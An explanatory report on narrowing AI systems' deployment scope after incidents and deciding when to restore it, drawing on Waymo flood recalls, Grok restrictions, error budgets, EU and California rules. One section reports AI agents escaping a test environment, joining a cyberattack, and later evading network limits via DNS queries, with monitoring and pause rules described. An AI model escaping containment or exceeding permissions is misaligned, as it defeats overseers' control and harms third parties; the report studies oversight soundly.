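# Reducing an AI system's deployment scope after incidents, and deciding when to restore it

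## What deployment scope means and how operators reduce it

The deployment scope of an AI system is the set of tasks, places, conditions, users, permissions and degrees of autonomy that its operator or a regulator allows. After a failure, the operator often narrows that scope, sometimes within hours, and a regulator can order it to do so. Someone then has to decide when to widen it again. Robotaxi companies, chatbot makers and the laboratories that build the most capable general models have all had to do this. The terms they use come mostly from software operations, cybersecurity and vehicle regulation.

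Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made such a cut on April 20, 2026, after one of its cars, with nobody inside, came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but did not stop it, and the water swept the car into a creek. Within the day, Waymo used weather-related controls and edited maps to bar its cars from more of the times and places where they were likely to meet a flooded fast road. It described the change in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which got the new limits. Waymo was still developing software that stops for deep water, so the filing lists the narrower scope as an interim remedy, a measure used until a repair is ready.

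The interim remedy worked for a month. On May 20 more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush, and an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that its flood measures were in place, but that the storm was fast and unpredicted. Presumably the weather controls needed more warning than they got. By the next day Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Service in San Antonio had been paused since late April.

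### The dimensions of scope

An operator can cut scope along one dimension and leave the others alone. Typical limits look like this:

| Dimension | Robotaxi | Chatbot | Software agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Carries passengers, no deliveries | Answers questions, makes no images | Fixes bugs, publishes no releases |
| Place and conditions | City streets in dry weather | Only countries where a feature is legal | A test copy of the company's systems |
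| Users | Employees of the operator | Adults | A short list of approved customers |
| Permissions | No unprotected left turns | No web search | Reads files, cannot delete them |
| Volume | 50 cars | 20 messages an hour per person | Three copies running at once |
| Human supervision | A safety driver at the wheel | Staff review flagged chats | A person approves every command |

Operators often combine several of these limits. In January 2026 xAI faced an outcry over its chatbot Grok, which people were using to make sexualized images of real women and children without consent. The company first set a limit by user on January 9, when it restricted image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. But subscribers could still ask for the same pictures. The company then added a limit by task, which blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real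 people in revealing clothing. It also added a limit by place, which blocked the generation of such images in jurisdictions where they are illegal, according to the German broadcaster DW.

That November, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT by both age and topic. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gives teenagers less information about weapons and automatically ends chats when a user of any age appears to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

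### Containing a failure and repairing it

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a cybersecurity guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication comes afterwards and deals with what let the incident happen, for instance by finding and fixing the vulnerabilities an attacker used. For AI systems, the corresponding steps are containment, which reduces the system's contact with situations it handles badly, and repair, which changes how it handles them.

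A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. For the flood problem,

expected incidents = miles driven × flooded roads met per mile × chance that the car drives in.

Suppose a fleet meets two flooded roads a week and drives into half of them, causing one incident a week (these numbers are invented). If the operator keeps its cars away from nine in ten flooded roads, the expected number of incidents falls to 0.1 a week. It also falls to 0.1 if the operator instead fixes the software so that a car drives into only one in twenty of the flooded roads it meets. But the repaired fleet stays at 0.1 without a restriction, while the unrepaired fleet goes back to one incident a week when the operator lifts the restriction.

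The example also shows why the choice of exposure measure matters. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of operation in which an incident could occur. Containment cuts the rate per mile driven tenfold but doesn't change the rate per flooded road encountered.

In an earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo repaired its driving software, or at least tried to, instead of reducing its deployment scope. Waymo knew of 12 citations, and no collisions, linked to one driving behavior. Between November 5 and November 17, 2025, it installed new software in every affected vehicle to change what the driving system prioritized. US regulators call both actions a recall, so a recall doesn't necessarily mean that a company has fixed anything. In the flood case, NHTSA's notice (2026) lists the remedy as under development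 and the change in scope as interim.

Containment can be permanent. NIST advises organizations to consider how long each containment measure should last, and its examples are an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one that must be removed within two weeks, and a permanent solution. An operator might reasonably decide that its cars will never drive in floods.

For chatbots, it is less clear what counts as repair. If a developer adds a separate program that screens a model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones, this changes the product but not the model. Whether that is a repair depends on whether "the system" means the model or the product. The distinction matters because anyone who can reach the model without going through the filter gets the old behavior.

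### Restriction, suspension, rollback and withdrawal

A partial scope reduction leaves the rest of the service running. It is an operational restriction when a regulator imposes it on a permit holder, for example by banning freeway driving. A suspension temporarily stops all operation under a permit, or all access to a model. The same halt can be total for users and partial for the operator. Waymo's halt in Atlanta stopped all service for riders there, but the company still operated in other cities. A pause can also be followed by a repair, as in 2026, when Waymo paused freeway driving, began updating its software on June 16 and, according to NHTSA (2026), began to resume freeway driving on June 25.

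Rollback means replacing the running version of a model, or its configuration, with an earlier one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Unlike the other measures, rollback changes the system itself, so the service can stay open to everyone for every task. It removes faults introduced by the new version, but it also brings back any faults that version had fixed, and it doesn't help with faults that both versions share.

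An operator can withdraw a system permanently. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Few customers had come to depend on either system. The decision is much harder for a company whose model runs inside thousands of other firms' products.

### Staged rollout, operational design domain and safety case

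Operators usually widen scope by staged rollout, whether for the first time or after an incident. They release the system to a small share of use and then enlarge the share in steps. Software engineers call the small first release a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large services, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. Engineers send a little of the traffic to the new version, leave the rest on the old one as a control, and compare the two. If the new version fails on 20% of its requests but gets only 5% of the traffic, it causes failures on only 1% of all requests. This limits the harm to users but makes the fault hard to see in the total, so engineers have to track errors for each version separately. Under a stop rule, they halt or reverse the rollout if the two versions' results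 differ by more than a limit set in advance.

A canary release tests a system only under the conditions that occur during the release. Google's engineers warn that a release at a quiet hour won't reveal faults that appear under heavy load. By the same logic, a release during a week of dry weather won't show how a system performs in a flood.

The standard description of an automated vehicle's scope is its operational design domain, which covers the road types, places, speeds, weather and hours that the manufacturer designs the vehicle for and the regulator permits. Before the California DMV grants a commercial permit, it requires the applicant to complete test miles in the domain where it intends to operate.

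A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because the argument only has to cover that use, an operator that narrows the use has less to prove. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that California now asks for a safety case covering vehicle hardware, software and operational readiness.

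Safety cases can also be used to define an incident without requiring that anyone was hurt. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a safety case about national security risks before they release a frontier model, and that any event that weakens a claim in it should count as an incident. This definition fits Waymo fairly well. The San Antonio flood undermined a claim that the car will stop for deep water. The April 20 restrictions replaced it with a claim that the car will rarely meet deep water on a fast road, and the Atlanta storm weakened that claim a month later.

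### The deployment corrections framework

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, made what appears to be the first systematic attempt to work out scope reduction for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, they observed that most research dealt with checks before release and very little with what a developer should do once a dangerous model is already in use. Their answer was that developers should be able to restrict a released model quickly, for some or all users and for some or all functions. They called these restrictions deployment corrections and listed twenty of them in five groups:

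- Limits on users: block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list.
- Limits on frequency: cap the number of prompts, the model's calls to other software, its end users, or the applications that customers build on it.
- Limits on capabilities or features: shorten the text the model can take in at once, reset long sessions, stop customers from training their own variants, filter outputs, remove a dangerous ability by retraining, restrict how many users one running copy serves, or stop the model from setting itself new subgoals.
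- Limits on use: prohibit high-stakes applications, offer narrower single-purpose models, or cut off tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown: take the model off the market, cut the power, destroy it, or forbid its return until an independent review approves.

A range of measures is useful because a developer whose only option is a full shutdown will hesitate to use it. A shutdown breaks the products that customers have built on a model and may send those customers to a competitor. Smaller measures, such as halving the message limit or keeping only hospitals and power companies connected, let a developer act earlier and on weaker evidence. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats this point and describes the measures as a spectrum from which developers can combine what they need.

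The framework has two limits. It works only while the developer controls access to the model, typically by running it on servers that customers reach over the internet. Once the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are public or stolen, the developer can no longer cut off access. The list also mixes containment, such as blocking an account, with repair, such as retraining a model to remove an ability. O'Brien and colleagues concede in a footnote that one common method, training on human feedback, only steers a model away from dangerous outputs and leaves the ability in place.

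They built a four-stage process around the list and modeled it on a guide to computer security incidents that NIST has since replaced. In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, decides who has the authority to act, and arranges fallbacks for customers who cannot do without the service. In one of their examples, the threshold is demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting and decides to keep the model available only to safety-critical customers, while everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has dealt with the problem.

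In the next stage, monitoring and analysis, the developer tests the released model at intervals, watches inputs and outputs, collects outside reports, and sorts real incidents from false alarms. In the execution stage, the developer alerts the authorities, applies the corrections and starts the fallbacks. For this stage, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment from remediation, or repair. Disabling the account of the person designing the pathogen is containment. If the design is already circulating, containment of that incident has failed, but giving fewer users access to the model may still prevent the next one. Remediation means changing the model so that it no longer helps with such designs, then testing that the change works and has caused no new faults.

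The last stage, recovery and follow-up, has the least detail on restoration. O'Brien and colleagues call for a process to authorize redeployment, for extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and for "an extremely high bar" where a model has shown that it can cause a catastrophe. They don't specify how much testing is enough, what counts as success, or how the bar should differ for a smaller failure. Their hypothetical scenarios are no more specific. In one, a company lifts its message limit after several months, once it has identified the people who misused the model and added more tracking. In another, the company tests the model "to verify the issue has been addressed" and switches it back on.

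O'Brien and colleagues come closer to a usable procedure in a footnote on Covid-19 vaccine trials. When a participant fell ill, the investigator told the company, which passed the report to the regulator and an independent safety board. If the board or the company found the event concerning, the trial paused. The board then investigated and recommended restarting, staying paused, or restarting slowly with more testing, and regulators reviewed the recommendation. The paper uses this example to illustrate shared authority but doesn't apply it to its recovery stage. Its closing list of research questions includes what requirements should exist for redeploying a model or its features after a developer has pulled them.

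## Deciding when to reduce scope, and who decides

An operator can set a threshold in advance, meaning a result that will make it reduce scope, or it can wait for an incident and use its judgment. Waymo appears to have used judgment when it imposed flood restrictions in April 2026, on the same day that one of its cars ended up in a creek. With a threshold, it would already have had a rule, for example that if any car enters deep water, the fleet stays off that city's fast roads whenever it rains. Thresholds save time and leave less to argue about in a crisis, but they only work for kinds of failure that someone has foreseen.

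### Error budgets

The most developed thresholds come from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Its engineers aim for less than 100% reliability, because each further gain costs money and takes people away from new features, as Google's *Embracing Risk* explains. They call the target a service level objective, and the failures that it leaves room for are the error budget:

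error budget = 1 − target.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets an error budget for an imaginary game service with a target of 99.9%. If the service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, its budget is 0.1% of them, or 1,000 errors. When errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases except top-priority fixes and security patches. Releases resume when the service is back within its target.

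Suppose this service normally fails on 500 requests in four weeks, about 18 a day, and a bad release then causes 700 extra errors in one afternoon. The total is 1,200, so releases stop. If the everyday errors continue at the same pace, releases stay frozen for four weeks, until the bad afternoon is no longer in the four-week count. If the engineers eliminated the everyday errors immediately, the total would fall by 18 a day and releases could resume after 12 days.

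Either way, the freeze can end before anyone has found the fault. Thurgood's policy separately requires that if a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget (200 errors here), the team must write a review of it and take on at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. But the team doesn't have to finish that task before releases resume.

A freeze is a blunt measure that "can be seen as a last-resort action" (Google Cloud, 2018). In related scenarios, Google Cloud describes milder steps that come before it. Automated alerts first warn the reliability engineers that the target is at risk. If the engineers conclude they can't protect it alone, they call in the developers. The engineers block releases once the service has exhausted its 30-day budget and nobody has found the root cause.

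Error budgets have to be adapted for AI systems. A release freeze suits online services because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, by Thurgood's figure, and the version already running is usually fine. If a chatbot is giving dangerous advice, its operator has to restrict its use, and freezing updates might delay the fix. Error budgets are also designed for failures that are frequent and do little harm, such as failed requests to a game server. For severe failures, such as a car driving into a creek, the budget is zero, so the threshold for reducing scope has to be a single incident or, better, a warning sign beforehand.

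### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a threshold of this kind in 2026, after relying on its judgment in an emergency. In July, thousands of its AI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI then stopped its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and paused one kind of training for two weeks.

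OpenAI then published a standing rule in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

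By OpenAI's own wording, the teams do the pausing themselves and must pause if they remain in doubt. Fortune's reporter Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this as an automatic pause, but only the default is automatic. Even when everyone keeps to the schedule, up to an hour can pass between detection and pause, which is a long time for software that can attack another company's servers. Nolan reports that Anthropic, which had its own incidents that summer, built a tool that automatically blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

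OpenAI wrote the rule for its internal training and testing, where a false alarm wastes some computing time and causes delay but doesn't cut off any customers. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

On September 20, a month after the announcement, an agent in a test got past the network restrictions by using a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn reports that OpenAI then stopped running its most capable models altogether, rather than pausing only that run. It planned to resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more adversarial testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed during the incident. The 30-minute rule can't help when the detectors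 miss the activity or the mechanism for stopping a run doesn't work.

### Weighing the costs

Where no threshold applies, the decision-maker has to compare the cost of restricting with the cost of carrying on. After a single incident, the main unknown is usually whether the fault is systemic, so that it will recur whenever similar conditions come up, or a fluke. A simple rule is to restrict when

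p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the fault is systemic, H is the daily harm of continuing if it is, and C is the daily cost of restricting. H and C have to be in the same unit, which in practice means putting a price on injuries.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the fault is not a fluke (p = 0.2), in which case continuing would cause $50,000 of harm a day (H), while restricting the system costs $5,000 a day (C). The expected harm of continuing is 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000 a day, twice the cost of restricting, so the operator should restrict the system even though the fault is probably a fluke. The break-even probability is C/H, which is 0.1 here.

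Now suppose engineers search the fleet's logs for a second case of the same error. If the fault were systemic, they would have an 80% chance of finding one. If it were a fluke, there would be none to find. They find nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

p = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.05.

The expected harm falls to about 2.4 a day, less than the 5 a day lost to the restriction, so the operator should lift it. If the engineers had found a second case, p would have risen to 1 and the expected harm to 50 a day. If the search takes two days, restricting the system in the meantime loses 10, while continuing carries an expected harm of 20, which is the usual reason to restrict first and investigate afterwards.

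The same formula helps explain why OpenAI's teams have to rule out that an alarm is real, rather than just think it unlikely. If H is 5,000 and C is still 5, the break-even probability is one in a thousand. After half an hour of investigation, a team will rarely be that sure an alarm is false unless it has an obvious innocent explanation.

After one incident, p is close to a guess, and H may be little better. With p at 0.2 and C at 5, the operator should restrict if H is 50 and carry on if H is 20. So it's worth trying a range of plausible values before trusting the answer. If the answer changes within that range, a better estimate of whichever number changes it would be most useful.

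C also has to include the harm from people switching to worse alternatives. When a robotaxi service stops at night, some riders will drive themselves home tired or drunk. When a company blocks medical questions on its chatbot, some people will use a less reliable one. Suppose the 5 in the example covered only lost revenue and inconvenience, and the alternatives cause 6 a day in extra harm. C is then 11, so the operator should keep the service running because C is more than 10.

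This harm is hard to measure, because a robotaxi company has data on its own cars but not on crashes involving former riders who drove instead. The company also benefits from a high estimate. It would be reasonable to ask for evidence, such as crash rates of human drivers on the same roads at the same hours, before giving the argument much weight. An operator can also reduce the harm by arranging fallbacks in advance, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend for customers who can't do without a model.

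The operator bears most of the loss from restricting the system, while other people bear most of the harm from continuing. If the operator in the example expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost trust, it weighs 0.2 × 10 = 2 for continuing against 5 for restricting, and carries on when it should have stopped. This is a good reason to give someone else the power to restrict. Regulators, though, are biased towards restricting too much, because the public will blame them for a crash they could have prevented but rarely for the rides people missed.

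### Who has the power to restrict

The operator can act fastest, since it has the data and the controls. Within the company, the decision may belong to an engineer on duty, an executive or a safety committee like those at Waymo. A regulator can suspend a company's permit, as the California DMV did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. A government can issue an order, as happened in June 2026 with Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A court can also order a halt, but only after someone sues and persuades a judge.

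California has some of the most specific legal triggers. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules, the department can impose an operational restriction when the problem doesn't call for a full suspension or revocation of the permit. Section 228.24 then separates cases in which the department must give 30 days' written notice from cases in which it may act at once. These are the main grounds:

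| Subject | 30 days' notice, 228.24(a) | Immediate action, 228.24(b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | Good cause to find an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury | An "imminent hazard" |
| Honesty | Incorrect or misleading information in an application or report | Misrepresentation of safety information about the driving system |
| Undisclosed changes | Failure to report a change within 10 business days | Cars on the road with autonomous functions missing from the application |
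| Recalls | No separate ground | An open NHTSA recall of the driving system, for the recalled vehicles only |
| Licenses and paperwork | Lapsed insurance, or no timely reply to the department's questions | A suspended license to make or distribute vehicles |

The two tracks also differ in whether the cars keep running during a dispute. If a company challenges a 30-day notice within ten days, the department must hold a hearing before the order is due to take effect, and the order is postponed if the department hasn't decided by then. After an immediate order, the company has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force meanwhile. In the worked example, the expected harm is 300 for a 30-day wait and 150 for a month's restriction. Notice makes sense for paperwork lapses, where the daily harm is low, but much less sense for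 a dangerous fault.

Much therefore depends on whether the DMV calls a danger an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard, and section 228.24 doesn't tie either term to a number of incidents. The recall ground is clearer. A recall like the one Waymo filed over flooded roads, with the final remedy still in development, would presumably count as open. The department could then suspend every affected car in California at once, even though the company had reported the defect itself and already restricted its fleet. In principle, this gives companies a reason to delay filing recalls. But the department can choose not to suspend the cars if the company's interim remedy seems good enough.

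The EU's AI Act gives several parties duties and powers that start at different times. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

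*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal stops a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organizations that already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. This differs from an American vehicle recall, which may leave all the affected cars in use.

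Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, organizations that use a high-risk system, such as an employer with a hiring tool, must suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions. They must do so without waiting for the provider to act.

Neither duty applies yet, because the European Union postponed both in a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

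The authorities' powers took effect sooner because the amendment didn't change the Act's general application date (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). That date is August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, which also sets out the procedure. A national authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system doesn't comply with the Act, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission normally have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice that the Act bans.

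Until the high-risk requirements apply, this power mainly covers banned practices and breaches of the Act's transparency rules. From December 2, 2026, the bans also cover systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, the use of Grok that xAI restricted in January. When a company builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, as xAI does, the amendment generally gives enforcement to the Commission's AI Office, which has the same powers as a national authority. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the underlying model.

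*Chapter IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of that part of the Act, also sets a deadline for the authorities, who must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report of a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property. The flood in San Antonio and the agents' attack on Hugging Face both called for a decision within hours. In cases like these, the operator will nearly always have to impose the first restriction.

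### How much to leave to judgment

Operators of frontier models have written down little about when they would act. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' published safety frameworks. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers set well-defined escalation protocols and rehearse them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which came a year later, fills part of this gap for the company's training runs, but it doesn't specify when OpenAI would withdraw a released model from customers or call in a government.

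Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, made a similar complaint about the 2026 training pauses. He told Nolan that the field needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company that decides case by case does so under commercial pressure, and outsiders have no written rule to check its decisions against.

Still, a rule that nobody can override will sometimes impose a restriction that makes no sense, so Thurgood's policy includes exceptions. A team that has exceeded its error budget may keep working on new features if a company-wide network failure or load testing used up the budget. A robotaxi company with a limit on crashes would need a similar exception for crashes in which another driver hits one of its parked cars. Staff can also avoid a restriction based on incident counts by classifying an incident as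 something else, so the policy requires reliability work when miscategorized errors have hidden a breach of the target.

The stronger argument for judgment is that thresholds can't cover failures nobody has imagined. *Article 82* of the EU AI Act provides for such failures. Once the high-risk rules apply, an authority that finds a system fully compliant but still risky must require the operator to remove the risk.

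Restricting a system should probably be easier than keeping it running. Anyone responsible for safety should be able to restrict it before it reaches a threshold, while continuing past one should require a named person and a written reason. The threshold then sets the minimum response. This arrangement makes sense where a day of unnecessary restriction does little damage compared with a day of serious harm, but it suits a service that people depend on less well. The choice of the named person also matters, because that person may have a conflict of interest. Thurgood's policy sends disagreements to the chief technology officer, who may also have promised customers the new release.

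## Choosing what to restrict

An operator restricting a system has to choose which part of its scope to cut. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo could have barred its cars from fast roads in heavy rain, from all roads in any rain, or from the whole city. Any of these restrictions could have kept the car out of the creek, but they differ in how many other incidents they would prevent and how much harmless driving they would stop.

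### Matching the restriction to the failure

An operator can sensibly start by looking for a condition that was present in every incident. The operator then checks whether the system can reliably detect that condition and whether the same fault could occur outside it.

The condition also has to be less common in ordinary operation than in the incidents. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has had ten incidents, eight of them in daylight. If the cars drive 80% of their miles in daylight, the incident rate per mile is the same by day as at night, so the incidents give no reason to restrict daylight driving. But if eight of the ten happened in rain, and only 5% of miles are in rain, the rate is about 76 times higher in rain than in dry weather, and rain is a good candidate for a restriction.

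This comparison helps little after a single incident, because every detail of that incident was present in 100% of incidents. On April 20, for example, the Waymo was empty, in San Antonio, on a 40 mph road and facing deep water. Engineers have to judge which details mattered from their understanding of how the failure happened, and they may be wrong.

A robotaxi can easily recognize some conditions, such as the time of day or being on a freeway, but it has much more trouble measuring how deep a puddle is. A system that handles a condition badly may well be bad at recognizing it too.

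The two remaining questions can be put into a formula. If everything else stays the same,

share of incidents remaining = 1 − s × r,

where s is the share of incidents that happen under the restricted condition, and r is the share of those in which the restriction takes effect in time. If both are 0.9, the restriction leaves 19% of incidents. If r is only 0.5, it leaves 55%, even though the operator has identified the condition just as well.

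These are some common matches, with the ways they go wrong:

| Failure | What to cut | How the cut can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on one type of road | Place | The fault also occurs on other roads |
| Errors in bad weather | Conditions | The weather changes faster than the forecast |
| Harmful output on one topic | Task | Users reword the request and the filter lets it through |
| Misuse by a few people | Users | They open new accounts |
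| Damage by a software agent | Permissions | The agent reaches the same data through another tool |
| Errors that build up in long chats | Volume, by capping the length of a chat | Some errors come in the first few messages |
| Cause unknown | Volume or human supervision | Fewer cars still fail at the same rate, or the supervisor reacts too late |

Microsoft capped the length of chats when its Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023.

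A restriction around schools would have missed many of the places where Waymo's cars could pass school buses illegally. According to NHTSA, Waymo's 2025 recall concerned cars that had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo was asked to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. But school buses also pick up children on residential streets far from any school, so s would have been well below 1. Keeping the cars off every bus route while the buses were running would have matched the problem better, but it would have removed much more of the service. Waymo changed the software instead, and its cars continued to make illegal maneuvers around school buses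 after a fix, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo expands pause to four cities as robotaxis keep driving into floods* (2026).

### California's four restrictions

Section 228.22(b) of the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists four operational restrictions that the department can impose on a robotaxi company:

- a smaller daily fleet, in all or part of the area where the company operates
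- a smaller operational design domain, for example fewer areas, road types or kinds of weather
- shorter hours
- a test driver or support staff in the car

The list isn't exhaustive, and the department can combine the measures. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways under its power to act immediately against an imminent hazard, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

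The first three restrictions reduce exposure, and the fourth changes the risk per mile. But a limit on hours or on the operational design domain also changes the average risk per mile, because it removes some kinds of driving and leaves others. Suppose a fleet drives 80,000 miles a week by day, with one incident per 100,000 miles, and 20,000 miles at night, with six per 100,000. Suppose also that a person in the car would prevent three out of four incidents. (All these numbers are invented.)

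| Restriction | Miles per week | Incidents per week | Incidents per 100,000 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half the fleet | 50,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No night driving | 80,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A person in every car | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The night ban prevents more incidents than halving the fleet and removes less than half as much driving. It also halves the average incident rate, although the cars drive no better on any given street at any given hour. If night driving were no more dangerous than day driving, the ban would leave 1.6 incidents a week, and halving the fleet would prevent more.

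A fleet cut makes most sense when nobody knows what the incidents have in common, or when they have several causes. For example, California had Cruise halve its fleet in August 2023. A cut may also reduce incidents by a larger share than it reduces the fleet when several cars cause a problem together, as when a group of stalled robotaxis blocks a street.

Putting a person in the car is the only one of the four options that changes what happens once the car meets a hazard. How much it helps depends on the person's job. A test driver can brake before the car reaches the water, while support staff who can't take over may only be able to help once the car is stuck. It's also expensive, because the company has to pay for the person as well as the self-driving system.

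A smaller operational design domain only works if the car stays inside it. Section 228.08(a)(3) requires manufacturers to certify that they have designed their cars to be incapable of driving autonomously outside the declared domain. A map is enough to keep a car off a type of road or out of a neighborhood, but to keep it out of a flood, the company also needs to know where the water is, and Waymo didn't know this in Atlanta.

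### Why Waymo's flood restrictions failed

On April 20, Waymo introduced weather controls and map changes as the interim remedy in recall 26E026. These excluded conditions with an elevated risk of encountering what the NHTSA filing calls "a flooded, higher-speed roadway", so the restriction depended on knowing in advance when and where such roads would flood.

Waymo told TechCrunch that roads in Atlanta were flooding before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo described these alerts as only one of its inputs, but the others evidently didn't make up for the missing alert. In an earlier storm in San Francisco, Waymo's app told customers that service had paused because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In the formula, r was high for storms that forecasters saw coming and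 low for sudden ones, which are the most likely to catch a car on the road.

The restriction was also too narrow. Waymo had limited its cars' access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur, as Transport Topics reported in *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). But water also collects on slow streets. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for AJC, was riding in a Waymo during the Atlanta storm and got stuck three times. First the car pulled over into a flooded church parking lot, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College. It then got stuck under a bridge after taking the lane with more water, while cars in the other lane got through. A parking lot is not a higher-speed road, so the restriction would not have covered it even with perfect weather warnings.

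Knudsen's ride suggests that the defect was broader than the recall described. The filing describes a car that detects water and slows but doesn't stop. Knudsen said that hers entered the water near Morehouse College at normal speed. It either failed to detect the water or classified it as shallow, and neither is the fault Waymo had reported. The filing leaves the space for the cause blank. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

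Waymo's public statements don't make clear whether the empty car got stuck that day because warnings came late or because the restriction covered only fast roads. In either case, a car that the restriction didn't stop was no better at handling water than the one in San Antonio. Any restriction based on the weather would miss some floods, such as one from a burst water main. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how its cars would respond to that.

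The full pause that followed in Atlanta and three Texas cities solved both problems by keeping the cars off every kind of flooded road, but it also stopped all the safe trips there. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that a pause was right in the short term but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather.

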